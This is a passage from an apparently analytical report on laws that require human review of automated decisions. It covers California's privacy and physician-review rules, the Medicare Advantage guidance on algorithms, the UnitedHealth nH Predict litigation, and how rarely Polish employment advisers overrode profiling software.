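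Alternatively, a business can let the software decide and offer an appeal to a person. The business then doesn't have to offer an opt-out, but its other duties remain. According to Mondaq, the appeal reviewer must also know how to interpret the software's output and have authority to change the decision.

An earlier draft, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), would have covered many more tools because it included technology that "substantially" facilitates human decisions, for example by producing a score that a reviewer treats as a key factor. Under the final version, a bank can rely heavily on a credit score without any of these duties, as long as a loan officer analyses the file and may depart from the score. The EU's Court of Justice reached nearly the opposite result in the SCHUFA case, ruling that heavy reliance on the score made it an automated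 decision.

The privacy agency and the state's attorney general enforce the regulations. A rejected applicant can complain to them but cannot sue under the privacy act, which allows private lawsuits only over certain data breaches. A separate California law on health insurance allows only licensed clinicians to make some refusals.

### Defining the task and protecting the reviewer

Suppose a reviewer reads 100 files carefully and overrides the software in the 30 where she finds it was wrong, and her manager then cancels her bonus. The British and Californian rules define her task, but neither protects her from being punished for doing it. She would have to rely on general employment law, which in California lets employers dismiss most staff without giving a reason. A rejected applicant might use the cancelled bonus as evidence that the reviewer's colleagues lack the discretion or authority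 to disagree with the software, but that would not restore her bonus.

At a delivery platform in one of the four countries that met the deadline, the Platform Work Directive should protect a reviewer who overrides suspensions, provided that she counts as an overseer. The directive both describes the overseer's powers and protects their use, which neither of the other two laws does. It is weaker when a reviewer approves all 100 suspensions without reading them. Those decisions would count as automated in Britain or California, but under the directive a lawyer would first have to persuade a court that a person who only clicks "approve" has not taken the decision.

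The two kinds of rule also produce different evidence. A definition gives the person affected a standard for judging the company's records, if a court or authority can obtain them. Protection encourages reviewers to override the software, and perhaps to tell an inspector later what managers said about it. British and Californian authorities will have to investigate without reviewers' accounts unless reviewers are willing to risk their jobs.

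## Medicare Advantage: the 2024 federal guidance on algorithms

Medicare Advantage plans, which are run by private companies, insure many Americans over 65 and cover care such as rehabilitation after a stroke. The federal rules for these companies regulate the grounds for refusing care and the qualifications of the person who reviews a refusal. They do not define a reviewer's power to override software or protect a reviewer who uses that power.

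### How an insurer decides on a nursing-home stay

Insurers check whether the care that a doctor requests or provides is medically necessary and therefore covered, a process known as *utilization review*. They may do this before treatment, when the doctor asks for prior authorization, or during treatment. In 2023 Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 50 million prior authorization decisions and refused 3.2 million requests, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, made fewer than 400,000 such decisions.

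Suppose the stroke patient moves from the hospital to a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. Medicare covers the stay only while the patient needs skilled care every day and, as a practical matter, can get it only as an inpatient there. The patient no longer qualifies once therapy at home would be enough.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes how the country's largest health insurer applies this test. Its subsidiary naviHealth employs about 1,500 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, to follow patients during their stays. A coordinator sets dates for checking whether the patient still qualifies, collects documents from the nursing home, and then either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director. Only naviHealth's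 medical directors, about 122 physicians, may refuse care.

Before any of these checks, naviHealth's prediction tool, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will stay, how much function they will regain and what help they will need afterwards. Coordinators use the estimates to plan the discharge and to help choose the review dates. UnitedHealth also says that the coordinators remain responsible for those dates, and that medical directors do not rely on the tool when they refuse care.

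Even if UnitedHealth's account is accurate, the prediction can influence when coverage ends. If the tool predicts a stay of 17 days, the coordinator might schedule a review for day 16. In a borderline case, a physician who reads the file carefully and has never seen the prediction might then refuse further days. If the review were on day 24, the patient would get another week of covered care first. Physicians also see only the cases that coordinators refer to them, so pressure on coordinators can affect the result before a physician is involved.

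### The binding rules

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, issued final rule CMS-4201-F in April 2023. The rule has applied to coverage since 1 January 2024. Its two most relevant provisions are in Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

Section 422.101 limits the grounds on which an insurer may refuse care. Every decision about medical necessity must take account of all of the following:

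- Medicare's coverage criteria;
- whether the care is reasonable and necessary under the Medicare statute;
- the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes;
- where appropriate, the views of the insurer's medical director.

An insurer may add its own coverage criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established. It must publish them and base them on current evidence in widely used treatment guidelines or clinical literature. Medicare already has detailed criteria for skilled nursing facilities, so an insurer would struggle to justify an unpublished rule that stroke patients go home after 17 days.

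Under section 422.566(d), if an insurer expects to refuse all or part of a request on medical grounds, "a physician or other appropriate health care professional" must review the decision before the insurer issues it. The section does not require this review for approvals. According to the text in FindLaw's *Organization determinations*, the reviewer must know Medicare's coverage criteria and hold a current, unrestricted licence in a US state or territory. CMS also expects the reviewer to have expertise in a field of medicine or health care that suits the service, so a dermatologist would be a poor choice for a dispute about stroke rehabilitation.

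Under this section, a qualified person must review every refusal on medical grounds before the plan issues it. But the section doesn't specify how long the review must take or expressly give the reviewer power to change the result. A patient could argue that a review requires that power, whereas the European data protection guidelines and California's privacy regulations state this explicitly.

A physician who signs a refusal without opening the file may satisfy the wording of section 422.566(d). The insurer would still have breached section 422.101(c), because nobody considered the patient's history or the treating doctor's recommendation. If the refusal letter describes the patient as walking unaided but the therapist's notes from that week describe the patient as unable to stand, that would be good evidence that nobody considered them.

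### What the 2024 memo adds

Insurers asked CMS whether the new rules prevented them from using algorithms or artificial intelligence. The agency replied on 6 February 2024 in its *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements*. Software may assist with coverage decisions, but the insurer is responsible for ensuring that the software complies with the rules. An algorithm does not comply if it determines coverage from a larger data set instead of the individual's medical history, the physician's recommendations or the clinical notes.

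CMS is most specific about post-acute care, which is care after a hospital stay. A tool may help predict how long a patient will need this care, but an insurer cannot end it based on "that prediction alone". The patient must no longer meet the requirements for that level of care when it ends, and the insurer can determine this only by reassessing the patient's condition before sending a termination notice. For example, an insurer cannot send a notice on 1 March ending coverage on the 18th just because software predicts that the patient will be ready to leave then. Similarly, an algorithm alone cannot justify refusing a hospital admission or downgrading it to an observation stay.

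An insurer could evade the word "alone", like "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR, by claiming that a physician also glanced at the file. The duty to reassess makes this harder because the insurer needs evidence that this patient no longer qualified, whatever the software predicted and whoever read the output. But CMS does not specify who must reassess the patient or whether that person must see them, so a review of documents from the nursing home might be enough.

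CMS reasons that published criteria do not change by themselves, so insurers may not use artificial intelligence to shift their criteria over time. Insurers also may not use a predictive tool to apply criteria they have not published. A model that learns from new data and gradually starts to recommend earlier discharges could violate these limits. CMS says insurers should check a tool for bias before using it.

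The memo does not mention overriding. CMS does not ask insurers to give reviewers a way to reject a prediction, to record how often they do so, or to protect them if they do. The omission makes some sense, because these rules do not treat a prediction as a decision, so there is nothing for a reviewer to override. But the memo gives little help to a coordinator whose manager expects predictions to come true. An instruction to meet them would contradict the memo only if the insurer then ended care based on the prediction or while the patient still qualified for it.

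The memo is guidance and does not bind insurers, though the regulations behind it do. DLA Piper's *CMS issues FAQ to Medicare Advantage organizations* (2024) notes that much of the memo repeats what CMS had already written. Manatt's *CMS Weighs in on the Use of Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence* concludes that insurers may use AI as a tool but cannot fully delegate decisions to it. CMS bases most of its statements about algorithms on section 422.101(c), so an insurer that ignores those statements risks breaching that section. The duty to reassess is more open to challenge in court because the section lists what an insurer must consider but does not mention a fresh assessment.

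In late 2024 CMS proposed a binding rule on artificial intelligence in these plans. It would have required insurers to provide equitable access to services whether a person or an automated system was involved. The proposal mainly addressed discrimination and would not have created a power to override automated decisions. In April 2025 CMS omitted the provision from that year's final rules but left open whether it would return to the subject. The 2023 rule remains the main reference, and UnitedHealth cited it in February 2026 when describing how CMS regulates its reviews.

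### Audits, sanctions and appeals

CMS planned to audit insurers serving about 88% of Medicare Advantage members in 2024 for compliance with the new rules. Physicians working for the agency would review denied requests and decide whether the insurer had applied Medicare's criteria correctly. Auditors would also check that denials came from reviewers with suitable expertise and that insurers had published any criteria of their own.

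Rereading the files works well for finding wrongful refusals but less well for finding reviews done in name only. If a physician approves 50 refusals without reading them and 45 happen to be correct, the auditors will find five mistakes and may attribute them to ordinary error. CMS's description of the audits does not mention override rates, time spent per file or staff targets, which could reveal the cause.

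CMS can send an insurer that breaks the rules a notice of non-compliance or a warning letter, or require it to submit a plan to correct the problem. In more serious cases, CMS can fine the insurer or restrict its marketing and its enrolment of new members. None of these measures is specific to algorithms, and CMS does not seem to have publicly penalised an insurer for how it used one. However, CMS might fine an insurer for wrongful refusals without mentioning the software that recommended them.

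Patients can challenge a refusal themselves. If an insurer ends coverage in a skilled nursing facility, the patient can make a fast appeal to an independent review body. The insurer must then prove that its decision was correct and explain in detail why the patient no longer qualifies. Patients therefore don't bear the burden of proof, which hurt the Uber drivers in their first case.

Potter reports that patients appealed only about 12% of refused prior authorizations in 2023, although more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. A successful appeal restores only one patient's coverage and does not stop the insurer from using the same software in the same way for other patients.

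### The lawsuit over nH Predict

In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023, patients and families want to represent everyone whose benefits UnitedHealth refused because of nH Predict. Their own cases date from 2022 to March 2024, so many of the refusals came before the new federal rules applied.

The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) sets out their allegations. In May 2022, Gene Lokken, aged 91, fell and broke a leg and an ankle. After a month without physical activity, he began physical therapy in a nursing home. UnitedHealth paid for his stay from 1 to 20 July, then stopped because it considered further days not medically necessary. The therapist's notes recorded "Paralysis/Weakness", but the family alleges that UnitedHealth did not review them. The family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for his care until he died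 a year later.

Another plaintiff, Glennette Kell, won an appeal in September 2023, but alleges that a new refusal had arrived the day before. She received a third refusal in October and lost her appeal against it, although she says she still could not walk. After each refusal she asked which doctor had decided that she no longer needed care, and she alleges that UnitedHealth would not tell her. Without that name, a patient can hardly find out whether the reviewer read the file.

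The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians. The tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of patients in a database of six million. According to the plaintiffs, its predictions do not allow for individual circumstances.

UnitedHealth denies this. It says that only physicians refuse care on medical grounds, that they apply Medicare's criteria to each person, and that they do not rely on nH Predict. The company also disputes some of the individual accounts. For example, one plaintiff alleges that UnitedHealth refused to authorise his inpatient rehabilitation, but its records show an approval.

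UnitedHealth says that coordinators stopped using nH Predict for prior authorization in May 2023. The company calls it a care-support tool and says that the results are shared with providers and caregivers, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The plaintiffs allege that staff rarely if ever gave the reports to patients or their doctors, and refused requests for them, saying the information was proprietary.

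According to an early ruling in the case, UnitedHealth denied "any use of nH Predict". The judge may have been summarizing a narrower denial, since the company's 2026 filing describes how coordinators use the tool. The two sides now disagree mainly about what effect the predictions had on decisions.

### The 1% target

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth set targets to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the length nH Predict projected, and that it disciplined and fired employees who departed from the projections, even when patients needed more care. They rely on reporting by the health news outlet STAT. Potter traces the target to naviHealth's internal documents for 2023. No court has yet decided whether the target existed in this form or how managers enforced it.

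One per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. Nobody could plan a discharge that precisely, so the target probably applied to an average over many patients. For a coordinator with 50 patients, each predicted to stay 20 days, a 1% margin allows ten extra days in total. If one patient develops an infection and needs another 30 days, the coordinator can meet the target only if the other patients' stays total at least 20 days less than predicted.

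An agreement target like this would also tend to make the software look accurate. If coordinators arrange for patients to leave on the predicted date, the predictions will match the records, and a later version of the tool might be trained on those records.

The target could have had this effect without breaking the rule on who reviews refusals. Coordinators cannot refuse care, but under pressure to meet a target they could schedule earlier reviews and refer more patients to physicians. A qualified physician would still sign every refusal. To prove a breach of section 422.101(c), a patient would have to show that the physicians failed to consider individual circumstances or that they relied on the prediction.

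### The alleged 90% error rate

The lawsuit is best known for the allegation that nH Predict has a 90% error rate and that UnitedHealth knew this. The plaintiffs base the figure on their belief that internal appeals and administrative law judges, who hear later appeals, reverse more than 90% of refusals. For prior authorization, they put the figure at over 80%.

These are success rates for the refusals that patients chose to appeal. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the rate for other refusals could be much lower. If *a* is the share of refusals that patients appeal, *r* the share of those appeals that succeed, and *u* the share of the remaining refusals that were also wrong, then the share of all refusals that were wrong is

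*a·r* + (1 − *a*)·*u*

This counts every successful appeal as a wrong refusal, although some may succeed because the patient sent new documents. In Potter's figures for 2023, *a* is about 12% and *r* about 80%, so the first term is roughly 10%. If none of the patients who accepted a refusal qualified for care, *u* is zero and only about 10% of all refusals were wrong. If unappealed refusals were wrong as often as appealed ones, the total is about 80%. Appeals data cannot show which figure is closer to the truth, but an audit of a random sample of refusals could.

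Even a reliable figure would measure refusals rather than the software's accuracy. Potter's numbers cover prior authorization by all Medicare Advantage insurers, whether or not they used nH Predict. Measuring nH Predict's error rate would require comparing the days it predicted with the days patients needed, including patients whose stays UnitedHealth approved in full.

The plaintiffs' claim that only about 0.2% of patients appeal is weaker still, because it comes from a study of a different kind of coverage, insurance sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces in 2021. The Medicare Advantage figure for prior authorization is 12%, about 60 times higher. But that is still low enough to support the plaintiffs' underlying argument that an insurer can profit from wrongful refusals because most patients accept them.

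Several plaintiffs lost their own appeals, which is surprising if more than 90% of appeals succeed. This may be because patients who won quickly and got their care had less reason to sue.

### The claims that survived

UnitedHealth asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the patients had not finished the appeals process and that federal law displaced their state-law claims. Judge John Tunheim of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled on both arguments in February 2025 (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025).

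Medicare patients must normally go through four levels of appeal before they can sue, and none of the plaintiffs had done so. Tunheim excused them, partly because patients who went without care while they waited could suffer harm that a later payment would not repair. He also accepted that appealing might be futile, because the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth issued a new refusal after each successful appeal and paid the few claims that reached the late stages so that none could get to court. At this stage he had to assume that these allegations were true, and he did not find that they were. Patients suing Humana over the same tool make a similar allegation about payments late in the appeals process, according to the *Memorandum Opinion Order* (2025) in their case.

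UnitedHealth did better on its second argument. Federal standards for Medicare Advantage displace state laws on these plans, except those on licensing and insurers' solvency. Until 2003 the standards displaced only state laws inconsistent with them, but Congress removed that limit. Tunheim therefore asked whether each claim would regulate the same subject as a federal standard or frustrate that standard's purpose.

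The judge dismissed five of the seven claims: unjust enrichment, insurance bad faith, and three claims under state statutes in Oregon, Minnesota and California. The bad-faith claim, for example, would have required the court to decide whether it was reasonable to use nH Predict in refusing care. Sections 422.101 and 422.566, the federal rules that protect patients, already regulate how insurers make these decisions, so patients could not challenge the same conduct under state law. On this reasoning, state laws on physician review, such as California's, would probably not apply to Medicare Advantage plans either.

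The remaining claims are for breach of contract and of the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing. They survived because UnitedHealth told members in its documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care. The court can compare that promise with what happened without deciding whether anyone's care was medically necessary. In June 2025 Tunheim confirmed that the claims were limited to breaches of the terms in those documents.

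The promise is a narrow basis for testing whether reviewers had real authority. UnitedHealth can point to a physician who signed each refusal, so the plaintiffs will have to argue that a person who merely follows a prediction does not "make" the decision. European judges accepted a similar argument in the Uber case, but they were applying a law about automated decisions, not an insurance contract. UnitedHealth might also argue that care coordinators count as "clinical services staff". In that case, it would have kept the promise even if coordinators had a decisive influence, unless the predictions left them no real choice.

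The contract claim also depends on a promise that UnitedHealth chose to put in its documents. If an insurer removed such a promise, future members might be unable to bring this kind of claim, but the insurer's duties under the federal rules would not change.

### The evidence and the current position

UnitedHealth wanted the court to deal first with whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases, but in September 2025 the court refused to split the evidence-gathering this way. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), by Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins and dated 9 March, then set out what the company had to hand over.

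The order covers much of the evidence that would show whether staff could depart from the predictions. UnitedHealth must produce records of performance evaluations, pay and discipline going back to November 2017 for post-acute care coordinators and for medical directors who make recommendations about such care. UnitedHealth had called the request irrelevant and burdensome. Elkins refused to order it to produce the disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees, but she considered the coordinators' records directly relevant. If the 1% target affected anyone's bonus or dismissal, these records should show it.

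UnitedHealth must also disclose what its internal AI review board wrote about nH Predict, and documents on whether the tool's designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. It does not have to hand over the source code or the data behind the tool. Not having this material hurts the plaintiffs less than it otherwise would, because even a perfectly accurate tool would breach the promise to members if it had replaced the people who were supposed to decide.

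Some of the records must go back to January 2017, two and a half years before UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's services and nH Predict for these plans. Elkins wanted the plaintiffs to be able to compare records from before and after the change. She cited a US Senate investigation from October 2024, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the tool. The increase is suggestive, but UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's staff, procedures and software at the same time, so the effect of the software alone is unclear.

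The plaintiffs will also be able to contact some of the reviewers. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* reports that UnitedHealth must identify the medical directors and coordinators involved in refusing care to 300 potential class members. Former employees may be the most useful witnesses, because they know what managers told them about departing from predictions and have less to fear from UnitedHealth.

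The judge gave the company an extra month, until 29 April 2026, to produce the documents, as Hilton reported in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. In May the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the timetable for gathering evidence and for the dispute over whether the plaintiffs may represent other patients. On 10 August UnitedHealth asked to amend its formal answer to the lawsuit, and the plaintiffs oppose the request, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Notice of Hearing on Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026).

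No judge has yet ruled whether nH Predict replaced physicians. ArentFox Schiff expects the documents to stay out of public view. Patients outside the case may therefore learn what happened to staff who missed the target only if the plaintiffs' lawyers use the records in open court.

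## California's 2024 law on physician review of coverage denials

In July 2024, a committee of the California Legislature cited the lawsuit against UnitedHealth over nH Predict while considering *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), a bill to restrict insurers' use of algorithms. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill that September, and it has been in force since 1 January 2025. Under this law, only a licensed clinician, not software, may refuse care on medical grounds.

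### What prompted the bill

Senator Josh Becker introduced the bill on 13 February 2024, a week after CMS published its memo on algorithms in Medicare Advantage. He was worried by reports that automated tools were wrongly refusing doctors' requests, according to *SB 1120* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 2 July. The analysis also cites a letter in which Senator Elizabeth Warren and other members of Congress asked CMS to keep AI out of coverage denials until a systematic review of the tools was complete. Patients had meanwhile sued the insurer Cigna, alleging in their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) that its doctors refused over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

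As an example of how a medical algorithm can go wrong, the committee's analysis describes a hospital that trained models on data from 15,000 pneumonia patients to predict who was at greatest risk. One of the most accurate models recommended treating people with asthma as outpatients because they had died less often than other patients. Their death rate was lower because doctors automatically gave them extra care. An insurer's tool could make a similar mistake if it learned from stroke patients who recovered quickly thanks to intensive rehabilitation.

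The California Medical Association, which represents physicians, sponsored the bill. Associations of hospitals, dentists and cardiologists supported it, as did the campaign group Oakland Privacy. Doctors and hospitals have a financial interest in such a law because they earn more when insurers approve care. They did not ask for a ban on AI. Berdugo (2024), writing for the California Hospital Association, called it a valuable tool that could support a clinician's care planning but not replace it.

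Three insurers' associations opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. They said that insurers did not use these tools in isolation and that the law already required a competent professional to review requests. They objected most to language that they read as requiring the reviewer to have the same specialty as the requesting doctor, or a similar one. The final law does not require this, so an internist may deny a cardiologist's request if the internist is competent to judge the clinical issues.

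### Who may refuse care

The law amends two nearly identical provisions, section 1367.01 of the Health and Safety Code and section 10123.135 of the Insurance Code. Both already barred any "individual" other than a licensed physician or a competent licensed health professional from refusing or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. An insurer could have argued that the rule did not apply to software because software is not an individual.

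Under California's 2024 law, a software tool may not "deny, delay, or modify health care services" based even partly on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or competent licensed professional may determine medical necessity, and must do so "by reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

Software can still summarise the stroke patient's file, compare it with the insurer's criteria and recommend refusal, as long as a clinician then makes the determination. It can probably also approve requests by itself, because the same section of the law lets ordinary staff approve them and the managed-care regulator describes the new rule as covering denials, delays and modifications. Read literally, however, the law requires a clinician to make every determination of medical necessity, including a favourable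 one.

The ban on delays is harder to apply. Suppose the software approves simple requests within seconds but queues the stroke patient's request, which a physician reaches four days later. The software has arguably delayed care on medical grounds. But this reading would make almost any automated sorting illegal, so regulators will probably apply the ban more narrowly, for example to software that postpones a decision by demanding another examination.

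The law also covers only refusals based on medical necessity. If the patient's contract excludes a treatment, software may refuse to cover it without a clinician. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) notes that state laws of this kind do not necessarily cover such administrative decisions. An insurer could therefore try to present a medical refusal as an administrative one.

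### The duties on the software

An organisation that uses software to review medical necessity, directly or through a contractor, must ensure that the tool:

- bases its determination on the patient's clinical history, the circumstances described by the treating provider and other relevant information in the record, as applicable;
- does not rely solely on a group dataset;
- uses criteria that comply with state and federal law;
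- does not "supplant health care provider decisionmaking";
- does not discriminate unlawfully, and is applied fairly and equitably;
- is open to inspection by the regulator;
- undergoes periodic review and revision of its performance, use and outcomes to make it as accurate and reliable as possible;
- uses patient data only for its stated purpose;
- does not directly or indirectly harm the patient.

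The insurer's written procedures must also disclose how it uses and oversees the tool.

The word "solely" weakens the rule on group data. An insurer could say that a tool like nH Predict uses individual data because it compares the patient's details with those of past patients. The first duty is harder to satisfy this way. If the therapist's notes record that the stroke patient can't stand and the tool doesn't consider them, it has ignored relevant information in the record.

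The duty to avoid harm may be the broadest. If a wrong recommendation leads a physician to refuse care and the patient's condition worsens, the tool has arguably caused harm indirectly. A regulator could then act without proving how carefully the physician reviewed the case. The insurer would answer that the physician's decision caused the harm, but that defence would be weak if the physician had simply followed the recommendation.

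### What the law does not fix

California limits how long an insurer may take to decide but sets no minimum time for the physician's review. For care that is proposed or under way, the insurer normally has five business days after receiving the information it needs. It has at most 72 hours if the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to health. A regulator can penalise an insurer that misses these deadlines. If an insurer has too few physicians to meet them, its cheapest solution may be to have each physician spend less time on each file.

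The law also does not specify when the physician should see the software's recommendation. The physician must consider the patient's history, but may do so after seeing the software's finding of "not medically necessary". An insurer could instead have physicians form a view before seeing the output, as the Dutch data protection authority suggests for a sample of cases.

The law also does not mention performance targets or protect a physician who disagrees with the software. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) mostly restates the law and explains how federal rules against discrimination apply to the tools, without addressing any of these gaps.

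### A physician who approves every recommended denial

Suppose the software recommends 1,000 refusals in a month and a physician approves them all. The insurer could argue that the law specifies who decides and what that person must consider, but does not require the physician to disagree with the software. The law refers to the tool's "determination", so legislators evidently expected physicians to work with its conclusions. They set deadlines in hours and days in the same section, and could have set a minimum review time if they had wanted one.

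A patient's lawyer would rely on the words "by reviewing and considering", which describe how the physician must reach the determination. The lawyer would argue that a physician who signs without opening the file has not made a determination, and that the software has in substance refused the care. The drafting history supports this argument, because the text before the committee in July 2024 required only "considering" and legislators later added "reviewing". An insurer can claim that a physician considered a file in a few seconds, but its computer logs may show that the physician never opened it.

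The lawyer could also argue that the software had supplanted "health care provider decisionmaking". The insurer might reply that "provider" means the treating doctor, as it usually does in these sections. But in the Insurance Code text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), "physician or other health care provider" also describes the person who refuses a request. The Department of Insurance also includes medical necessity determinations in the decision-making that software may not supplant.

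The patient has the better argument if the physician did not read the files, because the words "reviewing and considering" would have no effect if the law allowed that. The insurer is right that a 100% agreement rate does not prove a breach, but it is a good reason for an inspector to check the logs and see whether the refusal letters contain details specific to each patient. The hardest case would be a physician who opened every file for 20 seconds, since the law does not define how thorough a review must be.

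Becker's *12 payers recently fined by states* reports that California fined Cigna $500,000 in autumn 2025 for refusing claims as "not medically necessary" without a physician exercising clinical judgment. The fine suggests that the state expects physicians to do more than sign refusals, although the description could also fit refusals that no physician saw. The article does not mention software or the 2024 law, and the older rule on who may refuse care could have been enough for the fine.

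### How the two regulators enforce the law

The Department of Managed Health Care (DMHC) enforces the Health and Safety Code section against "health care service plans", the state's legal term for managed-care plans. The Department of Insurance enforces the other section against health insurers, which the law calls "disability insurers". Both agencies can impose a penalty for each failure to comply, after giving the company notice and a chance to be heard. Neither section sets the amount. If a regulator treated each unread file as a separate failure, a company could face 1,000 penalties for 1,000 automatic approvals.

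The DMHC has stronger tools for finding breaches. It must check compliance during its periodic on-site survey of each plan and discuss the result in the survey report. Plans must also evaluate their own compliance, which includes looking for trends in complaints. The Insurance Code section contains neither requirement.

*Newly Enacted Statutes Impacting Health Plans (2024 Legislative Session)* (Phillips, 2024), a December 2024 letter sent on the DMHC's behalf, required plans to explain by 21 March 2025 how they and their contractors used software in these reviews. Plans also had to affirm that they would meet each duty. An affirmation that repeats the statute reveals little about what physicians do, but inspectors can begin with the explanations and the names of contractors.

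The Department of Insurance asked for more detail in its *Instructions for Utilization Review Policies and Procedures Filings* (2026), which required insurers to submit their current procedures by 1 August 2026 and describe how they followed each part of the section, not just restate it. The filings are public, so a patient's lawyer can compare an insurer's description with what happened in a particular case. The department's suggested headings include clinical criteria and deadlines, but not software or the time physicians spend on each file.

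As of late 2026, neither regulator appears to have announced a penalty or published an audit finding under the new software rules. The DMHC has penalised plans for other failures, including a $15 million fine against Anthem Blue Cross, announced in January 2026, for its handling of members' complaints (DMHC, 2026). *California fines Blue Shield of California $800,000 for delaying resolution* (2026) describes a second fine that September. Delays in handling complaints are easier to prove than careless reviews because the plan's own records show the dates.

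From 1 January 2027, a separate law, SB 1209, will also let the Department of Insurance fine insurers up to $20,000 per violation if they fail to correct problems found in its examinations (Alin, 2026, *California Insurance Law Holds Insurers Accountable for Exam Violations*). If examiners looked for and found physicians approving refusals without reading them, an insurer that failed to correct the problem could be fined.

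A willful violation by a health care service plan is also a crime under the Knox-Keene Act, the 1975 law that governs these plans. The legislature's summary of the bill does not mention a similar crime for insurers under the Insurance Code. A prosecutor would need evidence of intent, such as a message telling physicians to sign denials without reading the files.

### What patients can do

The 2024 law does not expressly let patients sue, but they can appeal a denial. KFF notes that everyone with private coverage can ask for an external review by a body independent of the plan. A patient can win an appeal and get the care without proving how the first physician reviewed the case.

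California requires the written denial sent to the treating doctor to include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, so the doctor can investigate the decision. The stroke patient's doctor, for example, could call the reviewer and ask what the therapist's notes said, and a reviewer who did not know might not have read them. By contrast, one plaintiff in the UnitedHealth case alleges that the company would not tell her which doctor had refused her care.

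However, the refusal letter need not say whether software was involved. The insurer must disclose its use of software in its written procedures, which patients can request, but these describe only the general process. This can make it very hard for patients to challenge a software denial in court. In the Cigna lawsuit, Judge Drozd held that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that the company's PxDx system had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. A Cigna medical officer had stated that the system did not process their claims, and the plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary.

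The judge allowed other claims to continue, including one for breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in the interests of the plan's members. That claim is based on the allegation that Cigna broke the terms of its plans by leaving decisions on medical necessity to PxDx. The surviving claims against UnitedHealth also depend on what the company promised its members, so in both cases the wording of the plan documents may matter more than a state law on physician review.

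### Plans outside California's reach

Many Californians get no protection from this law because federal law governs their coverage. The largest gap is in plans where employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves, often hiring an insurer only to process claims. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law on workplace benefits, generally exempts these self-insured plans from state insurance laws. KFF reports that most American workers with employer coverage are in such plans.

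ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of claims, but the federal government has not explained what this means when software is involved. In one case, the Department of Labor accused a claims administrator of automatically denying claims in bulk without assessing medical necessity for each patient. The case settled with the creation of a compensation fund, so no court ruled on how much a human reviewer must contribute.

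The DMHC does not apply the 2024 law to Medicare Advantage plans, which have their own federal rules. For plans in Medi-Cal, California's public insurance for people with low incomes, the software provisions apply only where the state obtains any necessary federal approval. The state had not done so when the DMHC wrote to plans in December 2024. The older rule that a qualified person must make the refusal has no such condition.

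### Other states and federal attempts to displace their laws

Several other states have passed similar laws. In Illinois only a "clinical peer" may refuse care on medical grounds, and in Texas the insurance commissioner may inspect an automated review system at any time, according to KFF. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* reports that from January 2027 Georgia will require a licensed provider to review and approve refusals, and will not allow AI output to override a clinical peer's judgment. The Trump administration wants to limit state regulation of AI. An attempt in Congress to ban such regulation for ten years failed in 2025, and that December an executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In 2026 the administration asked Congress to preempt "cumbersome" state AI laws while sparing general consumer protection laws. The National Health Law Program's *Federal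 AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* warned that states might back away from regulating for fear of litigation, although RISE counts seven that adopted new rules on AI in coverage decisions in 2026. California could argue that its law is ordinary insurance regulation, because the state allowed only qualified professionals to refuse care even before it added provisions on software. If Congress preempted only the 2024 provisions, that older requirement might survive, but insurers could again argue that a rule about "individuals" does not apply to a machine.

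## Whether reviewers use the authority they are given

A physician in California may overrule any denial that software recommends, but this helps patients only if physicians do so when the software is wrong. Evidence on how reviewers behave comes from Polish employment offices, Spanish police stations, and experiments with recruiters, lenders and clinicians.

### Job-seeker profiling in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, employment offices in Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes a 24-question questionnaire. The software filled in eight answers from existing records, and an adviser entered the rest during an interview. Each answer was worth between 0 and 8 points, according to GISWatch. About a third of people were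 placed in the lowest profile, which excluded them from most programmes. They could not appeal, so they depended on the adviser's power to change their profile.

Advisers changed the software's result in 0.58% of cases, according to ministry figures from 2015. Since 49.3% of advisers had changed a result at least once, many knew how to override the software but hardly ever did.

Besides the managers' bans that the EDPS described, advisers saw an on-screen warning that changes were logged, and they had to justify each change in writing. They also had little time to notice mistakes. In 2014 there was on average one adviser for every 234 unemployed people, and in 2015 about 69% of the interviews took four minutes or less.

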